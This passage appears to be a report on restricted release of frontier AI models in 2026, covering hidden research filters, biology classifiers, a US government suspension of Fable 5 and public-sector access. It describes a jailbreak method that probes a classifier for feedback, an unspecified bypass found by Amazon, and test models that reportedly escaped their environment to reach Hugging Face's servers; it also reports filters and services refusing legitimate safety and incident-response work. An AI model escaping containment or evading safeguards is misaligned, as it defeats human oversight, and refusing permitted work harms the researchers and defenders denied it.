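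Anthropic apologised the next day and said it would make the limits visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its explanation for hiding them. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible filter to learn what gets past it, so making one robust enough takes time, and it had wanted to release the model quickly. It also said it could target a hidden filter more narrowly, with fewer false positives.

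*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) describes a jailbreak method from the British government's AI Security Institute that repeatedly changes a prompt according to whether the classifier flags it. Hiding the filter makes this kind of probing harder because the attacker gets much less feedback. But the essay also asks why, if hiding a filter works so well, Anthropic didn't do it for cyberattacks, where a successful jailbreak would seem to matter more.

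### Why a hidden loss of quality is worse than a refusal

A researcher who gets a refusal knows which request failed. They can reword it, send it to another model or leave it out, and then report how many requests they lost. But if an answer is worse in a way the researcher can't detect, it goes into the results as a normal answer.

Suppose a researcher has an AI agent test two training methods, each of which succeeds on 60% of tasks without filtering. A hidden filter affects a fifth of the tasks for method A and none for method B, and the success rate on the affected tasks drops to 30%. Method A will seem to succeed on only 54% of tasks. Running more tasks won't correct the error, and will make the false six-point difference look more certain. If the filter were visible, the researcher could leave out the flagged tasks and compare the rest, although this works only if the flagged tasks are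 otherwise typical.

Hidden limits are especially bad for research on sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. If Fable 5 had done badly on an AI research task in its first days, an outsider couldn't have known whether it lacked the ability, was sandbagging or was restricted by Anthropic.

The doubt also affected researchers whose requests may never have triggered the filter. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that its author's friends in safety research couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the limits, so they were very hesitant to use Fable 5. Users also couldn't report mistakes they couldn't see, though user complaints had helped Anthropic make earlier filters more accurate.

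Anthropic expected that making the limits visible would lead to more false positives. One person who replied to the essay had already been switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. Opus 4.8 did the work well, and the user wrote that they would not have noticed the switch without the notification.

### The current rule and its effects

Anthropic still limits this kind of work, now with a visible filter. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives three examples of what the filter covers: systems for training a model across many computers, the design of AI chips, and low-level code for certain non-standard chips. Such requests to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 go to Claude Opus 5 instead, and the user is notified. In June, Anthropic had also named the systems used for pretraining, the first and largest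 stage of a model's training. Those systems are not among the current examples but may still be restricted.

Anthropic says the filter should not affect the vast majority of AI research, but warns in *Refusals and fallback* that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it. Security professionals and biologists can apply for lighter filters in their fields, but Anthropic mentions no such programme for AI research.

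Researchers who use the model through the API also have to check which model answered each request. If they have switched on automatic fallback, a single flagged request can send the rest of the conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Those later answers lack the usual marker of a switch, though each still includes the name of the model that wrote it. An experiment with long conversations could therefore mix answers from two models without the researcher noticing.

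Independent testers had similar problems in June, before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model handed about 8% of tasks to Opus 4.8 in the main index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. It refused about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Another firm, Vals AI, gave it graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 56% when Vals AI counted them as wrong, so neither score measures Fable 5's own ability. ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the secret test questions for 30 days.

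The evidence that filters have blocked safety research is thinner. *Model access for third-parties* predicted in June that filters would matter little, since its author hadn't seen outside safety researchers complain about refusals. Several then complained in the replies. One wrote that security filters had been "a huge issue" for work on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it may be working against its users. Someone at Forethought, a research organisation, said that Fable 5 fairly often blocked strategy work that involved only reviewing documents and thinking through ideas. A member of METR thought that working under Fable's filters all the time would badly hinder its measurements of how well models do AI research. These are a few comments from the model's first weeks, and they don't show how much work was lost.

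Some of the filters have since improved. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Anthropic promised in *Made with Fable 5.1* that users of its coding tool would see about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the security filters. That should help research on AI control, though penetration testing and writing exploits still trigger a switch.

The same release stopped users with new API accounts from rewriting earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's thinking. A safety researcher might do this to change one fact and see whether the model then behaves differently. Anthropic introduced the restriction to stop rivals from extracting Claude's reasoning, and said it would apply to all users with later models.

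### The biology filters

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon, and that harmful requests can look like ordinary research. Waiting for a more accurate classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, so the company chose to release it to everyone else while biologists waited.

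In early August, Anthropic replaced the classifier. It rewrote the rules on permitted and forbidden content, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, the new version reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. People could ask about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions.

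Professional researchers gained much less from the revision. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic described Fable 5 as not yet usable for professional biology. These researchers include people who study how AI might help someone create a pathogen, or how to defend against one. The 85% figure therefore doesn't measure how much safety research the revision unblocked.

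Those researchers need vetted access. In September, three months after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic enrolled the first members of its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Members can use Mythos 5.1 with filters designed for professional research. At that point only US organisations had access, though Anthropic planned to admit others. It still advises against using the Fable models for professional biology.

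### Do outsiders need the models that staff use?

Because AI now does part of the research, a company with stronger agents can study more ideas than an outside group with equally good people. *Model access for third-parties* calls for equal access for outside safety researchers, though not necessarily for the public. One reply says that most good safety work will probably happen outside whichever company is leading when it matters most. Even at that company, access to the best model might narrow to a small part of the staff.

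How much a wait costs depends on how much faster the newer model makes the work. If a team would work u times as fast with the newer model, waiting L weeks costs it

L × (1 − 1/u)

weeks of work. With an invented speed-up of 20%, the 15-week wait for a Mythos-class model would have cost 2.5 weeks. If the model had doubled the team's speed, the cost would have been 7.5 weeks.

The true figure for 2026 was probably well below 7.5 weeks. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI. This is only a rough guide to the speed of research, because progress also depends on computing power. Some tasks may have sped up much more.

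The formula also covers only researchers who use a model as a tool. For 15 weeks, researchers who wanted to study how Mythos-class models behave could do little but read what Anthropic and its chosen testers published.

*Model access for third-parties* also gave about a 10% chance that Mythos-class models would be the last that almost anyone could buy. So far this hasn't happened. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since put stronger models on general sale, though with filters, so outsiders have fallen months behind the companies' staff but haven't lost access altogether.

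### Does delaying public release leave society less prepared?

*Beware delaying public deployment* makes a broader argument, mainly about future models that could automate AI research. A company uses each new model internally to help build the next, so a model that has unintended goals, or serves only a few people, could pass those traits on to its successors before outsiders see it. Safety tests before public release would come too late to prevent this.

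Delaying public release also keeps the most capable models from people who might respond to the danger. As a result, voters and officials underestimate what AI can do, outside researchers have weaker tools and less to study, and power stays with a few companies. The essay therefore recommends delaying release only if the company also slows its development and internal use of AI.

The essay accepts that delay reduces misuse in the short term, and says the biggest drawback of early release may be that it helps competitors develop AI faster. It suggests that filters on frontier AI development, such as Anthropic's, might lessen this problem. So the restriction that angered researchers in June could also make early release easier.

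The argument is weaker as a criticism of how Anthropic handled Mythos Preview. The essay favours having released the model soon after training, largely because it posed little risk of a global catastrophe. But a model that poses little such risk can still help criminals hack hospitals, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start.

One reply to both arguments is that developers can give selected researchers early access. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to test its next models before release. The Future of Life Institute records that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, received employee-level access from Anthropic. This kind of access can speed up safety research without giving criminals the model. But it does little for public understanding, which is why *Beware delaying public deployment* argues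 that limited release misses most of the benefits.

It can also be hard for outsiders to tell which groups have been given access. In the replies to *Model access for third-parties*, a member of METR noted that it had publicly discussed its access only to models whose evaluations it had published, and had made no statement about Fable. Some thought this discretion was sensible because other groups would otherwise pester developers for the same access. Others thought that evaluators must be free to complain about missing access. If they aren't, the public can't judge how thoroughly anyone has checked a model.

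Supporters of delay also argue that it gives developers time to build better safeguards. The events of June support them, since Anthropic hid its limits on AI research partly because a robust visible filter would have taken longer to build. But the biology classifier improved after release, while everyone else was using the model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, argues that critics were comparing Fable 5 with an unfiltered Mythos when the realistic alternative was Opus alone. This is largely right for researchers who use the model as a tool and can see the filters, because when a request is blocked they get roughly what they would have had anyway, apart from the interruption and some extra cost. That doesn't help researchers who need to test the model itself.

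### Measuring the effect on safety research

No study seems to have measured how much restricted access has slowed safety research. The estimates of the gap between staff and outsiders are forecasts, and the figures on filters are counts of blocked requests, which may or may not have delayed a project. Existing data could give a better estimate of the slowdown.

The easiest way to start measuring the effect is to count published papers. Bucknall and Trager recorded the kinds of model that safety papers studied in 2023. A researcher could repeat the count for 2026, noting which model each paper studied, whether the authors worked for its developer, and how long after the model's release the paper appeared. If outsiders published as much about Mythos-class models as they had about earlier leading models at the same age, restriction probably did little harm to that kind of work. A shortfall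 would be harder to interpret, since researchers might have preferred a cheaper or open-weight model anyway. Papers also take months to write, so many of those delayed in the spring might not have appeared yet.

Developers already know when each person applied for access and when they got an answer. They could publish the median wait and the share of applicants they rejected, with separate figures for safety research. These figures would replace anecdotes, but they wouldn't show how much harm the delays do, because a wait does little harm if the researcher has other useful work to do in the meantime.

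Surveys could identify projects that researchers dropped or never began. Bucknall and Trager's 12 interviews did this on a small scale. A larger survey would have to account for possible exaggeration by researchers who want more access. Asking the same people every few months what they are working on would be more reliable than asking them to recall past projects.

The strongest evidence would come from a lottery. When a programme has more qualified applicants than places, the developer could randomly choose half to start immediately and admit the rest three months later. Because the groups would differ only by chance, a difference in how many experiments they completed would be good evidence of how much the wait had slowed their research. Mosk could not make such a clean comparison for cyber defence because Anthropic had chosen the partners itself.

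## Government approval and the suspensions of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary federal review of the most advanced AI models. By the end of the month, his administration had made Anthropic withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit three others to about 20 customers. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) found no clear fall in finished programming work while Claude Fable 5 was unavailable. This seems to be the only measurement of what users lost, and it doesn't cover security work.

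### The executive order of 2 June

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, gave several agencies 60 days to design the review. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, sets a classified threshold of hacking ability. A developer can ask whether a model it is building crosses that threshold. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and they jointly choose the "trusted partners" who will receive the model next.

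Under the order, the 30 days for review come before a model's release to trusted partners, although reports such as the Associated Press's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) described a review of up to a month before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners then have exclusive access, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days even if everyone followed the rules. According to the law firm Pillsbury, earlier reporting suggested that drafts had allowed a review of up to 90 days.

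The order also states that nothing in its section on model releases authorises mandatory licensing. That sentence limits only the order, so the government still had its powers under export-control law, and it used them ten days later.

The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where government, AI companies and infrastructure operators would coordinate their searches for vulnerabilities and decide which patches to send out first. If the clearinghouse works, it could reduce the duplicate reports that have burdened open-source maintainers.

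### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model, Fable 5 and the less filtered Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from using either version, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff.

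The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) identifies the document as an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to notify a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular product to foreigners. Export controls normally apply to things that leave the country, such as computer chips. Lawyers had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of software running in the United States as an export. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put the weights of the largest closed models under export control, but the Trump administration cancelled it before its main obligations took effect.

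The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the June directive the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the government has neither published the letter nor stated its legal basis. Other developers therefore have difficulty judging when they could receive a similar directive.

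Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, thinks the government intended the shutdown for Americans. In Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*, he argues that it used export control as the legal tool to block everyone. No published document confirms his interpretation.

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 therefore came back before Fable 5 even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because its users were few and known to the government, while Fable 5 relied on its filters for safety. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Until 7 July, subscribers on some plans could use no more than half their weekly allowance on it.

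| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Any customer | A small number of Glasswing partners | Not yet released |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations | About 20 approved customers |
| 1 to 8 July | Any customer | Approved US organisations | About 20 approved customers |
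| 9 July | Any customer | Approved US organisations | General release begins |

Glasswing partners outside the United States waited longest to regain access to Mythos 5. Anthropic was still negotiating their access when the controls ended, and Quartz (2026) reported on 9 July that only a small group of American organisations had the model.

### The security concern and Anthropic's reply

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It has not publicly explained its reasoning, but there is a reasonable case for what it did. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with filters in front of it, so if the filters failed, any customer could have used abilities that Anthropic had been keeping from the public since April. Officials could not know on 12 June how far somebody might extend the method, and they could reverse a suspension later, unlike an attack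 on a hospital or a bank.

Anthropic had also helped create the alarm. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said the company's chief executive had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks added that there was some truth to the warning (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

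Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, because weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws in its tests. It also objected that the letter gave no details of the concern and that, on the day of the shutdown, the company had received only verbal evidence. It argued that all safeguards in the industry have narrow bypasses, so recalling models for this reason would stop nearly every new release.

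Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but others agreed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research. He found no risk beyond those other public models already posed, and said that "pretty much nobody" in cybersecurity thought the action had a factual basis.

These comparisons are good evidence that the bypass, as Amazon demonstrated it, was harmless, but they can't rule out that somebody would have developed it into something worse. However, testers from Anthropic, the US and British governments and private firms had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a bypass that worked broadly. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and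 judged them extraordinarily strong. A pause of a few days, while officials checked what other models could do, is therefore much easier to justify than one of 19 days.

Part of the difficulty was that there was no agreed scale for how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score a bypass on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion. The scale would be more useful if officials adopted it too, since the companies drafting it want their models to stay on sale.

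Anthropic wants Congress to give the government the power to block unsafe releases, through a transparent procedure based on technical facts. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced the three GPT-5.6 models, of which Sol is the strongest. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned to open them to everyone that day but was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. OpenAI gave the government the names of the roughly 20 customers who took part but did not publish them. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved access customer by customer.

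OpenAI complied, but wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It accepted the delay as the best route to a wide release within weeks. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was choosing who got the model "company by company", without a legal basis or oversight.

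CAISI evaluated the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI began the general release the next day, 13 days later than planned. Neither side seems to have published the concerns, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay made the models safer.

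This went further than the order of 2 June. The order provides for developers and officials to choose early users together, but it does not give officials a say over when the public gets a model. The agencies also had not finished designing the voluntary review.

### The review since August

An official confirmed on 3 August that the review framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had not published it by mid-October. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists what the public doesn't know, including which models the framework covers, who has read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. A ban on sharing would affect safety testing, because Britain's AI Security Institute has been one of the main outside testers of these models.

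Conner, who works at the left-leaning Center for American Progress in Washington, had already set out the main criticism in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He calls the review "voluntary" in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI's consent two weeks after the Fable 5 order fits that view but doesn't prove it. Altman also gave his own reason for cooperating, saying that a company releasing powerful models to everyone must be confident in its safety claims.

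The secrecy makes favouritism hard to rule out. Conner imagines an administration that gives early access to its own party's election committee but not the other party's. The example is hypothetical, but when the government ordered the suspension, it was already in a separate court dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI. Still, Conner accepts that the action against the Mythos model may have been legitimate. Like Anthropic, he wants Congress to legislate a power to restrict models, which he would make temporary and open to challenge in court.

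In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists points out that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside the government can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres check the technical assessments, since they have the expertise and take no money from the developers. It also proposes that the government's standards institute publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

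Small developers also object to unequal access to the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that big companies have read them while open-source developers were largely left out. Developers who haven't seen the rules can't plan a launch around them, and may learn what they require only when a model is ready. There also seems to be no public record of how many models have been reviewed or how long each review took.

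### What users lost

The suspension cut off all Fable 5 customers and the few approved users of Mythos 5. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy, and that some companies' automated work stopped mid-task. Nobody seems to have counted these interruptions or estimated their cost.

To switch to another model, companies had to find every program that called Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those that automatically chose Anthropic's newest model. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their data rules and promises to customers before sending the same work elsewhere.

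Hua used the suspension as a natural experiment. Programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub propose changes as pull requests, which are merged into the project if they are good enough. Anthropic's coding tool can record which model helped. Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Claude Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Hua used difference-in-differences, the method Mosk applied to Project Glasswing.

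During the first three days, 82% of the Fable 5 group's pull requests in the main sample named Fable 5. That share fell to about 1% during the suspension, when 75% named Opus 4.8, and recovered to only 27% in the two weeks after Fable 5 returned. The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). With any tool or none, the developers opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the launch, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

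The study is better at ruling out a collapse in output than at detecting a modest loss. About 93% of these developers' pull requests were merged even before Fable 5 existed, so a perfect model could have raised the merge rate by only about seven percentage points. In a sample that Hua checked, developers had merged 95% of their changes themselves, so a merge shows that the developer was satisfied but is weak evidence of the code's quality. The study also couldn't measure how long each change took to write, so it would have missed any extra time developers spent correcting Opus 4.8's work.

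Developers also had only three days to come to depend on Fable 5. During the suspension, only about 7% of the group's pull requests named any Claude model or tool, so some developers may have moved their hardest work to another company's AI without this showing in their pull requests.

Hua found a similar result for five ordinary upgrades of Anthropic's models in 2026. After developers switched to the newer model, the share of changes merged within a week moved by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). This makes it less likely that a large effect was missed because the suspension was short, although the upgrade study has the same problem that nearly all changes were already being merged.

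No comparable measurement exists for security work. Many customers probably lost less than the headlines implied, because Fable 5's filters were already sending risky security requests to Opus 4.8, which stayed available. The suspension removed Fable 5's help with the security tasks its filters allowed. The approved users of Mythos 5 lost more, but they had had it for only three days. They had been using Mythos Preview since the spring and could return to it if it stayed available.

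Public vulnerability counts don't help much in judging whether the June suspensions slowed the search for flaws. Companies often publish flaws weeks after finding them, so a slower search in June could have reduced later counts. Those counts were rising so fast that the reduction could have gone unnoticed.

The GPT-5.6 delay is even harder to study because most customers had never had the models and so did not lose access to them. They went without an improvement for 13 days. If the models sped up work by 20%, the hypothetical figure used earlier for safety researchers, a team would have lost about two days of work.

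### Predicted harm to defenders and allies

While Fable 5 was offline, dozens of cybersecurity experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that cutting off access could slow the people who find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them. Scientific American cited flaws that Mozilla and Cloudflare had found using Mythos Preview as an example of this danger. Those results came from large companies with security staff using a restricted Mythos model, so they aren't evidence of what an ordinary customer lost with Fable 5.

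Swire worried that a rule weakening defences in Europe would also endanger the United States, because American banks depend on foreign ones. Woodward expected foreign customers to switch from American suppliers to Chinese ones. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together then spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. If AI follows the same course, the main cost of the June suspensions will be duplicated investment and lost customers over many years, which could far exceed any output lost in 19 days. The comparison is imperfect because an AI customer can change suppliers much more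 quickly than a country can launch satellites, which makes it easier to leave and makes an expensive national project less necessary.

So far there is little evidence of such a shift. Use of Fable 5 was low after its return, which may reflect lost trust. But the limit on subscribers' use, an American public holiday and the launch of another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, all fell around the same two weeks and could also explain it. Programmers' habits are also a poor guide to what foreign governments will do, since a government choosing what to build on for the next ten years has more reason than a programmer to worry about another order.

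## Adoption by public bodies

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, began testing Claude Mythos 5 in September 2026, three months after Anthropic released the model to selected partners. By then, the Canadian province of Alberta had already scanned 466 million lines of government code using Claude models that anyone could buy. Restricted release delays public bodies that want the strongest models, but much of the work needed to bring a model into government use would remain even if the models were released to everyone.

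### From release to use

A public body must first find out whether the developer will supply the model to it. It then has to buy the model, often under rules that require competition between suppliers. Its security staff test the system, and a senior official formally accepts the remaining risk of running it, a step US federal agencies call granting an authority to operate. The body must also decide what information staff may send to the model. It needs people who can use the model and fix the flaws it finds, and money to pay them.

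| Step | What restricted release adds | What remains under general release |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | An application and vetting, in some cases by the US government too | The developer's ban on certain countries or owners |
| Procurement | Fewer models and cloud services to choose from | Tenders and contract terms |
| Security authorisation | The developer's own security requirements | Testing and official approval |
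| Data rules | Compulsory records of how members use the model | Privacy law and rules on secret information |
| Staff and budget | Limits on how many people may use the model | Hiring, training and paying for repairs |

Data rules can prevent a public body from using a restricted model even if it meets every other access requirement. According to Anthropic, members of its Cyber Verification Program who access Claude through Google Cloud's Agent Platform must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and region they use. A ministry that forbids staff to send source code to an outside company would have to change its rules or get access another way.

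Some steps can overlap, so the total delay may be shorter than the sum of its parts. Suppose a ministry needs nine months for procurement, testing and training, and the developer takes three months to approve it. If the ministry can carry on with its own work during the approval period, it loses no time. If its security staff can't start testing until they have the model, it may lose all three months. A ministry can reduce the loss by doing its paperwork and using a public model to train staff while it waits.

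### Which governments had access

The US National Security Agency was among the first public bodies known to use a restricted model. Axios reported on 19 April, citing two sources, that the NSA was using Claude Mythos Preview even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic. At the time, the military was arguing in court that using Anthropic's tools threatened national security.

Two days later, Axios reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had no access. CISA is the main US civilian agency for cyber defence and helps protect banks and power plants. Nextgov's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026) reported that the White House budget office was discussing safeguards for a possible modified version of the model, but that an official stressed the office was not giving agencies access.

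CISA had reportedly received the model by June. Developments Today's *CISA reportedly gains a powerful new cyber AI tool* describes earlier complaints from federal technology leaders that the Office of the National Cyber Director had not briefed them properly on using the model to look for vulnerabilities. So CISA had to wait for the model and then may have lacked instructions for using it. It isn't clear whether Anthropic or the administration was responsible for the NSA getting access first.

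Britain had access to Mythos Preview in April through its AI Security Institute, which tested the model. The NSA's British counterparts told reporters that they could use it through the institute. Britain probably got access partly because the institute could offer Anthropic skilled testing in return.

The EU waited much longer. On 2 June, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that ENISA and NATO had received access. ENISA seems to have received only a promise of access by then. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported on 10 September that Anthropic had agreed three months earlier to provide Mythos 5, and that the European Commission had now confirmed ENISA's access. ENISA still could not use the newer Mythos 5.1. NATO does not seem to have confirmed its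 reported access.

American export controls explain some of ENISA's wait. They kept Mythos 5 from all foreign users for much of June, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for partners abroad when the controls ended. Neither side seems to have explained the rest of the delay. *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (BDM, 2026) reported that the talks had taken five months in total and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had released Astra only that month, so ENISA could evidently start testing a new model quickly once a developer gave it access, though it may have begun talking to OpenAI long before.

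Much less is known about central banks and financial supervisors. Anthropic's April and June announcements named none, and the only bank among the launch partners was JPMorganChase. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* notes that the company gave no details of the roughly 150 organisations it added in June. A supervisor without access has to rely on developers, other agencies and the banks themselves for information about the danger to banks. The secrecy also hides refusals, since a body that Anthropic turned down has little reason to announce it.

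### The US memorandum of 5 June

Three days after ordering the voluntary review of new models, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". It does not cover most hospitals, schools or local governments.

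Most of the memorandum concerns steps that come after eligibility. Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to change their procurement processes so they could quickly adopt models from several suppliers. The stated aim was to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. The agencies' own buying and approval processes are a likely cause of that gap. Restricted release can't have caused it, because the public models were on sale.

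The memorandum also orders shared testing methods, a training curriculum and faster hiring of technical staff. Shared methods could save agencies from repeating one another's tests. A plan for secure computing facilities was due within 90 days. It was to include a test range where agencies could try out AI systems for national security work, but the range depends on funding from Congress.

Two of the rules concern suppliers' power over the government. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, switch off, degrade or substantially change an AI system that national security staff depend on. Anthropic's vetted-access terms let the company narrow or withdraw access, so an agency would need different terms to meet this rule. Even those terms would not protect the agency from a government order like the one that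 made Anthropic switch off Mythos 5 a week later.

Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can make exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as testing or sharing threat information. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects the policies to become contract requirements. If officials used this rule against a developer that limits military uses of its models, their staff could lose some of the best tools, contrary to the memorandum's aim.

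Some critics think the government is moving too fast. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum gives only "lip service" to civil liberties. Privacy and legal reviews take time, but an agency that skipped them could use a model in ways that harm the public.

### Can government defenders use the models?

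Two months after the memorandum, *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026), published on the website War on the Rocks, argued that American defenders still could not use the tools they needed. Attackers use stolen accounts, leaked models or foreign software, while defenders must go through authorisation, procurement, compliance checks and audits. Ondrejka is the chief technology officer of Onebrief, which makes planning software for military commands, and acknowledges a commercial interest in easier access.

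The main example is a July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of models with loosened safety limits when the models escaped the test environment and reached Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first tried commercial services, which refused because the work involved submitting the attackers' commands and exploit code. It then used a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines and finished the job in hours, though such work would usually take days.

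The Hugging Face case is good evidence that safety filters can obstruct an urgent investigation. It is weaker evidence about government, because Hugging Face is a private company and procurement was not the obstacle. A public body using the same services would probably have met the same refusals, and its own rules might have prevented it from turning to a Chinese model. Anthropic's Defense Access tier now covers this kind of work, but only for defenders who applied before the attack.

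Ondrejka accepts that the filters exist for good reason, since this work is dual use and an intruder could steal an approved defender's login. The article therefore calls for a test range with named people in charge, firm deadlines and the power to buy systems. It also recommends that agencies test military planning software there, because a planning model can give confident but wrong answers about an enemy's options, and no one may notice until a crisis.

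A test range would help agencies decide which systems to trust, but they would still have to negotiate with the developer to get filters loosened or an application approved.

### Suppliers to the military, intelligence services and police

Companies such as Onebrief could face extra scrutiny if they applied to Anthropic's programme. Anthropic takes "a more cautious approach" to organisations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, citing a higher risk that somebody will pass the model's capabilities on or use them for another purpose.

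The concern makes sense for a model that finds vulnerabilities. A hospital that finds a flaw in its software wants it fixed, but an intelligence service might prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it against a foreign target. Anthropic built the programme for defence, but it would struggle to check what a contractor's customer did with a finding.

However, the rule could also slow purely defensive work. A small company that protects police databases may have only police customers, and more caution about its application could leave those databases less secure. Anthropic has not published what additional evidence such companies must provide or how many it has turned down. It is also unclear whether the same caution applies to the agencies themselves. The NSA was using Mythos Preview in April, so a spy agency may get access to a model more easily than some of its suppliers.

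The memorandum encourages national security agencies to use technology from suppliers "large and small". Anthropic's rule could make it harder for agencies to buy from the smaller firms, because a small specialist almost certainly counts as primarily serving the military, while a large contractor with many civilian customers may not.

Public bodies that protect others could also need extra approval. If Anthropic treated hospitals as a national cyber agency's customers, the agency might need the same approval that a security firm needs before it could scan their networks.

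### Alberta's work with public models

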